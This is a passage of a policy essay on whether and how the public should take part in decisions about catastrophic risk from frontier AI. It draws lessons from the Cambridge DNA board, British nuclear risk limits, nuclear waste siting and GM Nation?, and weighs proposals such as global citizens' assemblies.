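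The board had to decide only whether experiments at the second-highest of four safety levels could harm public health in Cambridge. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones.

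The board could only make recommendations, which the council could turn into law. In February the council voted down the mayor's amendment for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's proposals, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The new rules required safety training for the people doing the research, and required the committees overseeing it to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists. The national guidelines required neither, according to the National Library of Medicine. Including technicians was useful because they would have been among the first people exposed to an escaped organism. On the four-level scale, the board's work counts as involving and came close to sharing the decision.

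George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. One weakness is that the board ran itself like a jury, which could favour the side with the better presentation. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favour of the research had the more polished case. The existing data also supported them, so they may simply have been right. But a frontier AI company could afford much better presenters than its critics could, so a similar board would need its own advisers.

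Public oversight continued after the vote. By December 1977 a second citizens' group was monitoring the research, with advice from members of the first, as Dahl reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977). Three years later the city's biohazards committee heard residents argue for three hours with Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert over a laboratory planned by his company, Biogen, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans* (1980). Biogen moved in, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

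This success story warrants caution. Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate recombinant DNA research at their universities, but people cite those cities far less often. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a well-known history of the controversy, also sat on the Cambridge board.

### Britain's limits on nuclear risk

A planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, indirectly led Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, to name a probability of disaster that it would accept. The Cambridge board did not have to do this. Layfield's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987) reports on the hearings, which ran from January 1983 to March 1985. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector, heard from the state-owned electricity board and from objectors, who received no public money for lawyers or experts. He could only advise ministers, who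 approved the station in 1987.

Layfield also recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), then invited comments and published them. A second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992.

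HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it, and they accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is. Above an upper limit, HSE normally rules out an activity whatever its benefits. Below a lower limit, it does not usually ask for more precautions. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost of further precautions.

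| Who or what is at risk | Chance per year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | Above 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable, except for unusual groups |
| A member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable |
| A member of the public, from a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the design |
| Any individual | Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |
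| 50 or more people, in one accident at a major industrial site | Above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

A plant has to meet both the individual limits and the limit for large accidents. Suppose 6,000 people live near a chemical works, and there is a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 60 of them. Each resident's risk is 1 in 400,000 a year, well within the individual limit. But HSE would call the explosion intolerable, because it would kill more than 50 people and has a more than 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

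HSE based these numbers on the risks people already lived with, rather than asking them what they would tolerate. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter, which happened to match the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) later set a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The limit is based on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames whose dangers HSE had studied. Parliament discussed the findings, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects a political judgement about one place. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam failures, so anyone who applies it to AI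 has to justify the comparison.

The public took part at the consulting level. HSE officials wrote the 1988 document with advice mainly from specialists. In the clearest change to the revised version, HSE adopted the benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations because of findings by Michael Barnes, the inspector at Hinkley Point. It kept its general limit of 1 in 10,000. Even so, HSE rejected the view that experts should have the last word. It wrote that final judgements about tolerability were also for "the people who have to bear the risks", and left Parliament and the public to weigh those risks against the benefits of nuclear power.

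The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also worked with rough estimates. In 1988 it put the yearly chance that plant failures would cause an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million. Human error was hard to quantify, so HSE allowed for it by treating the true figure as somewhere between that and 1 in 100,000. An AI company could publish a risk tolerance and an equally rough estimate of whether it was meeting it. The company's estimate would be much less reliable, since it would have no records of past failures, but it could still state what risk it would refuse to take before it was able to measure its actual risk.

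### Communities that could refuse nuclear waste

Finland, Sweden and Canada gave local communities a say over where to bury spent nuclear fuel, including the chance to refuse it. Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki agreed to host a repository, and parliament endorsed the plan the next year. In Sweden, the waste company withdrew from the municipalities of Storuman and Malå after residents voted against further investigation in the 1990s. It later chose Forsmark, and the local council consented in 2020. Canada's waste organisation invited communities to volunteer in 2010. In 2024 it selected a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to go forward.

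The United States imposed a site instead. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, against the state's wishes. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The state kept fighting the project in court and in Washington, and the Obama administration halted it around 2010. The country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its nuclear power stations.

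Communities that could refuse a site shared the decision, which is the top level of the scale. Their power of refusal gave the waste companies a strong reason to answer questions and to leave places where they were not welcome. But consent explains only part of the contrast with Nevada. Eurajoki and the Forsmark area already had nuclear power stations, so many residents worked in the industry and much of the waste was already there, whereas Nevada had no nuclear power stations. The Canadian process also left open who should count as the local community, and people along the planned waste transport routes complained that nobody had asked for their consent.

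### GM Nation?

Britain's 2003 debate about genetically modified (GM) crops attracted tens of thousands of people but gave them much less influence. An advisory commission had recommended a public debate before the government decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. The debate, *GM Nation?*, ran for six weeks that summer under an independent board. Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, report that around 20,000 people attended open meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Because anyone could take part, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population as a check. This group met twice and researched the subject in between.

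More than half of participants opposed growing GM crops under any circumstances, and 86% did not want to eat GM food, according to Just Food. Immediately afterwards, the polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people for *GM Food* and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared equivalent answers from the two groups and found that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, which was more ambivalent.

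GM companies went further and claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that the debate's chairman rejected this. According to the Open University, critics questioned whether the group of 77 showed that the wider public shared the activists' values, and the organisers then played down the claim that it did.

The government announced its decision in March 2004. Hansard (2004) records that Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, approved one kind of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. She based the distinction on field trials of how growing the crops affected wildlife. When an opposition MP asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett replied that the commission had never intended a referendum. The company behind the maize pulled out anyway, according to Liability Risk and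 Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*.

Another minister, Elliot Morley, later told Parliament that the public's response had "shaped our response". Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had little influence, because the government set policy on other grounds with no clear input from the results. Their account is more convincing because Beckett's decision on each crop followed the trial results. The public's caution may still have encouraged her to promise rules for growing GM and other crops near each other.

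Poor preparation made things worse. The evaluators received the board's final objectives only after the first workshop and could find no sensible way to measure some of them, such as running an "innovative" debate. The government published its economic study only a week before the debate closed and its scientific review after it had ended, so most participants had neither. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues note that the government had pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice, but that pledge could mean almost anything. A company that consults people about catastrophic risk should first say which decision is still open and what answer would change it.

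### Government consultations about AI

Governments have since asked for the public's views on AI and received far fewer replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They listed everyone whose response was public and grouped respondents by how they described themselves. They also examined how each government reached people, what background material it provided, how hard it tried to attract a broad group, who took part, and whether officials showed that they had used the comments.

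| Country | Subject | Open for | Responses | What officials did with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2023) | Safe and responsible AI | Two months | 510 | Published a report linking concerns to planned measures |
| United States (2024) | AI models with openly available weights | Five weeks | 326 | Mentioned the consultation in a report, without showing its influence |
| Colombia (2024) | A national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Just over a week | 73 | Said that comments had improved the roadmap |

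The American consultation, which covered models whose weights anyone can download, came closest to frontier risk because a company can't withdraw such a model if it proves dangerous. It drew roughly one response for every million Americans. Individuals sent 74% of the responses, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders rather than the broad public. The government publicised the consultation mostly through official channels and speeches at Washington think tanks. It asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

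In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the responses. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and added relevant contributions, but it did not highlight any changes in the document.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems fair for Colombia and the United States but harsh on Australia. The Australian government held twelve meetings with about 550 participants in total and answered particular submissions. Some submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards.

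The study also criticises all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations, but that is the wrong test. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and *GM Nation?* showed that a very large number of volunteers can still be unrepresentative. A random sample of a few hundred people would be better evidence of what the public thinks. The study's sample is also biased, because Aaronson and Moreno chose only governments that had published the comments they received, and less open governments may well do worse.

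### What carries over to frontier AI

AI companies release new models every few months, and the Sizewell inquiry alone took more than two years, so no company could hold such an inquiry before each release. A government or company could instead consult people about how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, apply the answer to each new model, and return to the question every few years. HSE likewise did not reopen the question of tolerable risk for every reactor. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 dates from the 1980s, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* page still presents the 2001 document as its inspectors' approach. Cambridge went from its first vote for a pause to a finished law in about seven months, which is a more realistic timetable for AI than Sizewell's.

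A harder problem is that nobody can draw a boundary around the people at risk from frontier AI, so a local veto of the Finnish kind has no obvious equivalent. People who live near a waste repository can vote on it. A town can refuse a data centre, but a model trained elsewhere would expose the town to the same danger. Cambridge had a smaller version of this problem, because an escaped organism could have spread to neighbouring towns, whose residents had no vote. A national legislature or an international body could hold a similar veto, though it would be acting for people who had not consented individually.

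The cases also differ from frontier AI in who had the authority to act. Cambridge's council could stop the experiments and HSE could refuse a nuclear licence, and neither was selling the technology. When an AI company consults the public about its own models, it chooses the question, pays for the exercise and decides what to do with the answer. It could copy the Cambridge board's methods exactly and still end up with a consultation closer to *GM Nation?*, unless it committed beforehand to act on the result or a regulator could enforce it.

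The Cambridge board's hundred hours of work are relevant to frontier AI because they are evidence that ordinary people can deal with a technical and frightening risk, though the board's members were hand-picked and had a specific question and access to scientists on both sides. A frontier company could give a random sample of citizens the same time and help. It would also have to show them enough about its models for a meaningful discussion, and some of that information could help an attacker. Cambridge had less of this problem because the dispute was mainly about accidents in university laboratories, where safety precautions could be discussed openly.

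## Arguments for and against a public role in catastrophic-risk decisions

Managing catastrophic risk from AI requires at least five decisions: which dangers to cover, how much risk to accept, whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whether its safeguards work, and what to do after an incident. A microbiologist is far better than a layperson at judging whether a model could help someone make a virus, but not at judging how large a chance of a pandemic is worth taking for faster medical research. An argument about public participation can therefore be convincing for one of these decisions but not for another.

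### Consent to a risk that others create

The most direct argument for a public role is that nobody should expose other people to serious danger without giving them some say. Releasing a powerful model could endanger everyone, including people who never use it, so by this reasoning everyone should have some say in how much danger a company may create. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took this view of nuclear power, and the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore takes the same view of AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

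One reply is that people put each other at risk all the time without asking permission. If drivers needed permission from every pedestrian, nobody could drive. This defeats any version of the argument that requires each person's consent. But pedestrians do have a collective say, because elected legislators set speed limits and decide who may hold a licence, whereas frontier AI has no equivalent of the speed limit.

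It also matters whether people chose the risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, describes limits that an advisory committee on flood defences derived from accident statistics. They range from a 1 in 100 yearly chance of death for mountain climbing, which people choose for enjoyment, to 1 in a million for living near a factory. Someone who never uses AI is more like the factory's neighbour, because they did not choose the risk.

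The Dutch committee used statistics on accidental deaths to infer what risks people accept, without asking them. A regulator could use the same method to respect public attitudes without consultation. The method would be of little use for AI catastrophes, because there are no accident statistics for them. People may also tolerate a danger only because they had no choice.

### How much risk to accept

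A second argument for a public role is that engineers can estimate how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill, but those estimates do not settle whether the benefits are worth the risk. Engineers have no special authority over that choice, so other people should take part in it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies three unavoidable trade-offs in setting a limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to take the cost of safeguards into account, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

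British safety policy can show how much depends on such a choice. HSE's criterion for a major industrial site tolerates an accident that kills 50 people at most once in 5,000 years. Suppose somebody wanted to extend that limit to larger disasters. The result would depend on how quickly the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths, N, rises:

tolerated frequency per year = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)^a

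The frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths if *a* is 1, and to the square of that number if *a* is 2. The figures below are illustrative, not an official limit for AI.

| Deaths in one event | In proportion to deaths | With the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 2,000,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | Once in 100 million years | Once in 2 trillion years |

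In the middle column, the average number of deaths stays at one per century regardless of the size of the accident, because each life counts the same whether people die separately or together. TU Delft calls this rule risk neutral. The right-hand column shows a risk-averse rule, under which a single disaster that kills 1,000 people counts as worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

Suppose biologists and security specialists agree that releasing a certain model would create a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk is well within the limit under the proportional rule but four times the limit under the squared rule. Even if the specialists agreed on every fact about the model, they would still need to choose between the rules to decide whether to release it.

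More research could narrow the gap somewhat. Part of the case for risk aversion is that a large disaster does further damage, for instance by overwhelming hospitals, and researchers can study that. But they can't discover how much extra weight a society should give to losing many people at once, and governments have chosen different weights. The Dutch reference line for industrial sites uses the squared rule and starts from a stricter point, so its limit for 50 deaths is once in 2.5 million years. That is 500 times stricter than the British figure, although the two are not fully comparable, because Dutch authorities may allow a site to exceed the line if they give reasons.

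People care about more than the number of deaths. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in southern England. HSE recounts that the historical risk from such activities was low, and that the government normally reserved formal licensing for things like explosives and nuclear installations. A public consultation nevertheless confirmed that people wanted providers licensed, and the rules came into force in 1996. People seem to have expected a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of children, which a calculation based only on deaths would have left out.

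However, even if a decision involves values and so shouldn't be left to engineers, it doesn't follow that the public should make it, since judges and regulators make value judgements too. Surveys have also found that people's answers about risk can change with the wording of a question. HSE believes its limits should come from long deliberation and negotiation that reflects what stakeholders value, which is a much better basis than a single poll.

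### Companies as judges of their own risk

A company that releases a model collects the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm if something goes badly wrong. People tend to interpret uncertain evidence in their own favor, so the company is poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues conclude that setting risk tolerances "cannot be left to industry actors alone".

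Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They also note that AI companies often judge a new model by the risk it adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. If that baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb without anyone approving the total. For example, if each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, companies would be accepting about 2.6 times the original risk after ten releases, though each could truthfully describe its own increase as small.

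Companies reply that a catastrophe would ruin them too and that they know their models best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That may well be true, but a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a pandemic could cost the rest of the world far more. Companies' knowledge of their models is a reason to make them supply the evidence, but they can do that without also setting the limit on risk.

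The conflict-of-interest argument justifies taking the decision away from companies. It doesn't establish that ordinary people should make the decision instead, because an independent regulator would also remove the conflict.

### Harms that specialists miss

NIST's main reason for engagement is that outsiders know things an organisation doesn't. Specialists look for the dangers they were trained to find, so involving people in other places, who see different ones, should reveal more. Raman and colleagues give the example of infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair but that may be a catastrophe in a poorer one. A severity scale drawn up in California and measured in dollars could easily miss this difference.

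Many people have experience relevant to an engineered pandemic, even though nobody has everyday experience of the attack itself. A nurse knows what happens on a ward during an outbreak, and a volunteer programmer knows how strangers gain the trust of a project's maintainers. This is a good argument for consulting people with particular experience, but a company could act on it fully without consulting the wider public.

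### Consent and trust

The last supporting argument is that people accept decisions more readily, even unwelcome ones, if they had a fair part in making them. Developers need public acceptance because angry voters can block data centres and demand bans, so consultation is in the developers' own interest. HSE similarly wrote that a good decision depends on interested parties being content with how it was reached.

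Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, by a former Meta employee who worked on the company's public forums, cites Taiwan as evidence. Audrey Tang, then its digital minister, launched new online tools and changed how the government communicated, and citizens' trust reportedly rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. It is hard to say how much of that rise was due to Tang's work, because Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and was widely admired for its handling of the pandemic in 2020.

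Trust is also the wrong aim if the company doesn't deserve it. A consultation that made people comfortable with an unsafe model would leave them worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. The prospect of gaining trust gives companies a motive to consult the public, but the case for consultation has to rest on the other arguments.

### Expertise and secrecy

The oldest objection to public participation is that the subject is too difficult. On this view, specialists should decide because judging a dangerous model requires knowledge of biology, computer security or machine learning that most people lack. In its document on nuclear risk, HSE reported that many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for the public to grasp. Some also believed that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that public discussion merely provoked objections.

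HSE disagreed and published its figures, arguing that many people did worry about industrial risks and ought to have an accurate account of them. The Cambridge residents' board also managed a difficult subject, though it took months to answer one question. Randomly chosen citizens would still be poorly suited to checking whether a virology test was sound, but the case for public participation does not depend on their doing so.

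A large public body also can't examine all the evidence about a model, because some of it could help an attacker and is more likely to leak as more people see it. Vetting the members would reduce this risk, but those who passed would no longer be a random sample of the public.

This is a serious obstacle to public judgement on individual models. It matters much less for setting a limit, because people can choose between the two columns in the table above without knowing how an attack would work. Participants would still have to trust someone's summary of the secret evidence, and that person should not work for the company whose model they are discussing.

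### Speed

Companies release models every few months, and an incident can unfold within hours, whereas a citizens' assembly takes weeks or months to organise. If the public has to decide, the decision may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He was urging governments to move faster, but the comparison applies at least as well to a citizens' assembly.

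The usual answer is to decide the general rule beforehand. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that an assembly could set the bounds of emergency action in advance, leaving officials free to act quickly within them. This would work for a foreseeable event, such as the theft of a model's weights, but less well for an unforeseen one, because broad bounds would permit almost anything and narrow ones could rule out a necessary action that nobody had thought of.

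The speed of AI development is also partly a choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said that industry, government and "society at large" might need the option to buy time. If companies set a pace that leaves no time for consultation, they can't justify the lack of consultation by treating that pace as outside their control.

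### Capture and decoration

Whoever organises a consultation chooses the question, the briefing material and often the participants. AI companies have the money to run consultations and a strong interest in the answer. They may get public approval for decisions they have already made. This would leave outsiders in a weaker position to object than if nobody had asked them.

NIST calls this "participation washing". Ziosi and colleagues report a similar worry about "pluralism washing", in which developers use technical methods to represent many values in a model without changing how power is distributed. Two essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* discuss online participation in the United States under President Obama and in Singapore. Both warn that online platforms can attract plenty of engagement without giving anyone real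 influence, unless an institution has committed to using the result.

Defenders of participation can answer that this objection is a reason to design participation well. An independent organiser could write the briefing, and the company could publish beforehand what it will do with each possible answer. Companies also influence the alternatives to participation, by choosing their expert reviewers and lobbying legislators. Still, the objection applies to the voluntary exercises that companies have run so far, many of which produced interesting findings but had no identifiable effect on a decision about severe risk.

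### No right sample

A fair sample has to come from everyone the decision could affect. An AI catastrophe could affect anyone on Earth and people not yet born, and no assembly can represent them all. On this view, no sample has the authority to accept the risk for everyone else.

A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would include about 180 from India, about 40 from the United States and one from Switzerland. Americans would object that most of the leading companies are subject to their laws. If the organisers gave every country equal weight instead, a citizen of a tiny country would count for thousands of times as much as an Indian. Both methods are defensible, and they could lead to different limits.

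Landemore answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is fair as history, but the people who were left out waited a very long time, and an irreversible catastrophe would leave no chance to correct anything. A better reply is that somebody will decide anyway, and at present that is the leadership of a few companies, who are far less representative than any assembly would be. The objection shows that an assembly's authority would be limited, so it is a good reason not to give one the power to approve a risk for the whole world, but a much weaker reason not to consult people at all.

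### Elected governments instead

Many people who want to take these decisions away from companies would give them to governments. A society uses elections to authorise some people to decide for everyone. Unlike a randomly chosen panel, legislators can compel companies to obey and can be voted out. The British parliamentary committee that reported in November also favoured giving these decisions to government. IChemE's *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, from a professional body for chemical engineers, describes government decision-making as established British practice for hazardous industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define limits on risk.

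American politics in 2026 shows a weakness in this argument. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls with different wording and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He is entitled to, since elected leaders don't have to follow polls and may know things that voters don't. But an election settles hundreds of questions at once, and voters rank AI low among them, so its result is very weak evidence of how much AI risk they would accept.

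Elections and consultation are also compatible. IChemE describes an arrangement in which Parliament decides with help from experts and in consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed. An assembly could advise a legislature in the same way. The objection therefore holds, at least within a democracy, against an assembly that makes the final decision, but not against one that gives advice.

### Matching the arguments to the decisions

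The table rates how strongly each argument applies to each of the five decisions. The ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably place some of them one step higher or lower.

| Argument | Which risks to cover | How much to accept | Has a model crossed a threshold? | Do safeguards work? | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For a public role* | | | | | |
| Those at risk deserve a say | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
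| It is a value judgement | Some | Strong | Weak | Some | Some |
| Companies have a conflict of interest | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Outsiders notice other harms | Strong | Some | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Consent supports trust | Some | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| *Against a public role* | | | | | |
| It needs expertise | Some | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Details must stay secret | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
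| Decisions are fast | Weak | Weak | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Participation can be captured | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |
| No sample is the right one | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Elected governments should decide | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |

Wide consultation is easy to justify when a company is deciding which risks to cover. The company can read and reject a suggestion with little effort, and missing a danger could lead to great harm. Specialists can check afterwards whether a suggested danger is plausible.

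Objections based on the need for expertise, secrecy or speed are weak when the decision is how much risk to accept, because people can discuss a limit openly and long before any particular release. The remaining objections are about who should speak for the public, and none of them supports leaving the choice to the company.

Ziosi and colleagues note that companies mostly judge each danger separately and rarely explain how to combine them. Suppose a company will accept a total yearly risk of 2 in 1,000, and its model poses three separate dangers of 1 in 1,000 each. Each danger is below the limit, but together they come to about 3 in 1,000, which exceeds it. Ziosi and colleagues list affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk, but list only developers, researchers, specialists and standards bodies among those who should work out how to add risks up.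 The arithmetic is a job for specialists, but the public has as much standing as anyone to judge whether a large benefit in one area can make up for a danger in another.

Specialists should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because this is mainly a technical finding and may rest on secret evidence. Some of them should be independent of the company, which has a conflict of interest.

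Testing whether a safeguard such as a filter works takes skill, and security researchers are the right people to try to break it. If they find that it stops 99 attempts in 100, someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and the answer follows from the limit on acceptable risk. Users also have evidence that the researchers lack. A hospital, for example, can report that the filter is blocking information its staff need.

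Deciding what to do after an incident involves several tasks. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* assigns the technical diagnosis to specialists and the emergency response to officials. An assembly would later review whether the institutions involved acted legitimately. That division is sensible, but it leaves out the victims. People whose systems a model attacked have evidence to give long before an assembly could meet.

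### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious current proposal, which Landemore and Tang made in September 2026, is for a citizens' assembly that would help the world slow AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already made the general case for choosing ordinary people by lot.

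Their reasoning comes from game theory. Several company leaders had said that AI development should slow down, but no company can safely slow down alone, and the American and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Every hunter would rather share the stag and settles for a hare only after losing trust in the others.

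Invented numbers show how this differs from a race in which everyone wants to win. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 7 | 4 |

If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, then slowing down is worth 5 on average and racing is worth 5.5, so it races. If it thinks the chance is 70%, slowing down is worth 7 and racing 6.1, so it slows down. The tipping point is about 57%. Both companies will therefore slow down without being forced to if each becomes confident enough that the other will.

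Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could do the verifying, and the assembly would be the witness. The witness is needed because, if the companies hire the evaluators and write the risk thresholds, a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less.

The proposal depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, the company would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see the contest this way, since he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a race could also ruin the winner. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

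An assembly of ordinary people would also have to rely on the evaluators to tell it whether a company was keeping its commitments. The assembly would contribute a limit that no competitor had written. The Chinese government might not see it as neutral, because Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Participants from authoritarian countries might also not feel free to say what they think.

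Global citizens' assemblies are at least feasible. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent one, with climate as its first subject.

### Consultation through chatbots

Landemore suggested a faster method in August because she doubted there was time to begin with assemblies. In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could approve, change or replace the text.

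The first stage is feasible. Landemore writes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. The interviewer asked how people used AI and what they hoped for, and a company could add a question about acceptable risk.

Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. The users of a few chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity. The models that summarise their answers have their own values, which *The Economist* found were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Outsiders would struggle to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. The final document would not be binding, though she hopes it would gain moral weight over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

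Another difficulty is that the companies would run the first stage, even though their conflict of interest is one of the main reasons for involving the public. Landemore wants the United Nations to keep them from owning the process. That would help with the final assembly but come too late to affect how the chatbots had asked the questions.

Tang's work in Taiwan relied more on people than on chatbots, using online tools such as Polis to find statements that opposing groups both supported. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces an interview with Tang by noting that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Discussion can go further because participants have to respond to each other's reasons. But a search for common ground would leave out a contested number, as in Anthropic's experiment with Polis.

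### The Citizens' Track

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is running it for now, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign calls for communities to hold their own assemblies on AI and for a global deliberation to feed into international decisions.

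The campaign focuses on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In July 2026 the Citizens' Track published recommendations for including citizens in the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

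This plan is more modest than Landemore and Tang's and probably easier to carry out. Local meetings are a good way to discover harms that specialists have missed. They are less suited to setting a limit on catastrophic risk, because each community would discuss its own concerns and somebody would have to combine the results. The Dialogue can't compel companies or governments to act, so they might ignore even a clear recommendation.

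### Limits set by regulators

Several research papers propose that public authorities make decisions about catastrophic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies experiment with risk limits now, that regulators explore the area, and that there be a wider discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept. It also advises against applying a limit mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. For now, it recommends using the limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

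Raman and colleagues want regulators to decide what levels of risk are intolerable, after deliberation among many groups, and to make each developer prove that its model stays below them. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. But a regulator would need enough skilled staff to recognise a bad proof.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* would instead enforce the public's choice through federal contracts. A randomly selected council would choose a small set of constitutions for AI models, and companies would have to adopt one to win the contracts. This financial incentive gives the proposal more force than most, but only over companies that want the contracts and only while the government is willing to apply the condition. Even then, a constitution governs a model's conduct and doesn't limit the probability that somebody steals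 the model or gets around its safeguards.

### What developers say about who should decide

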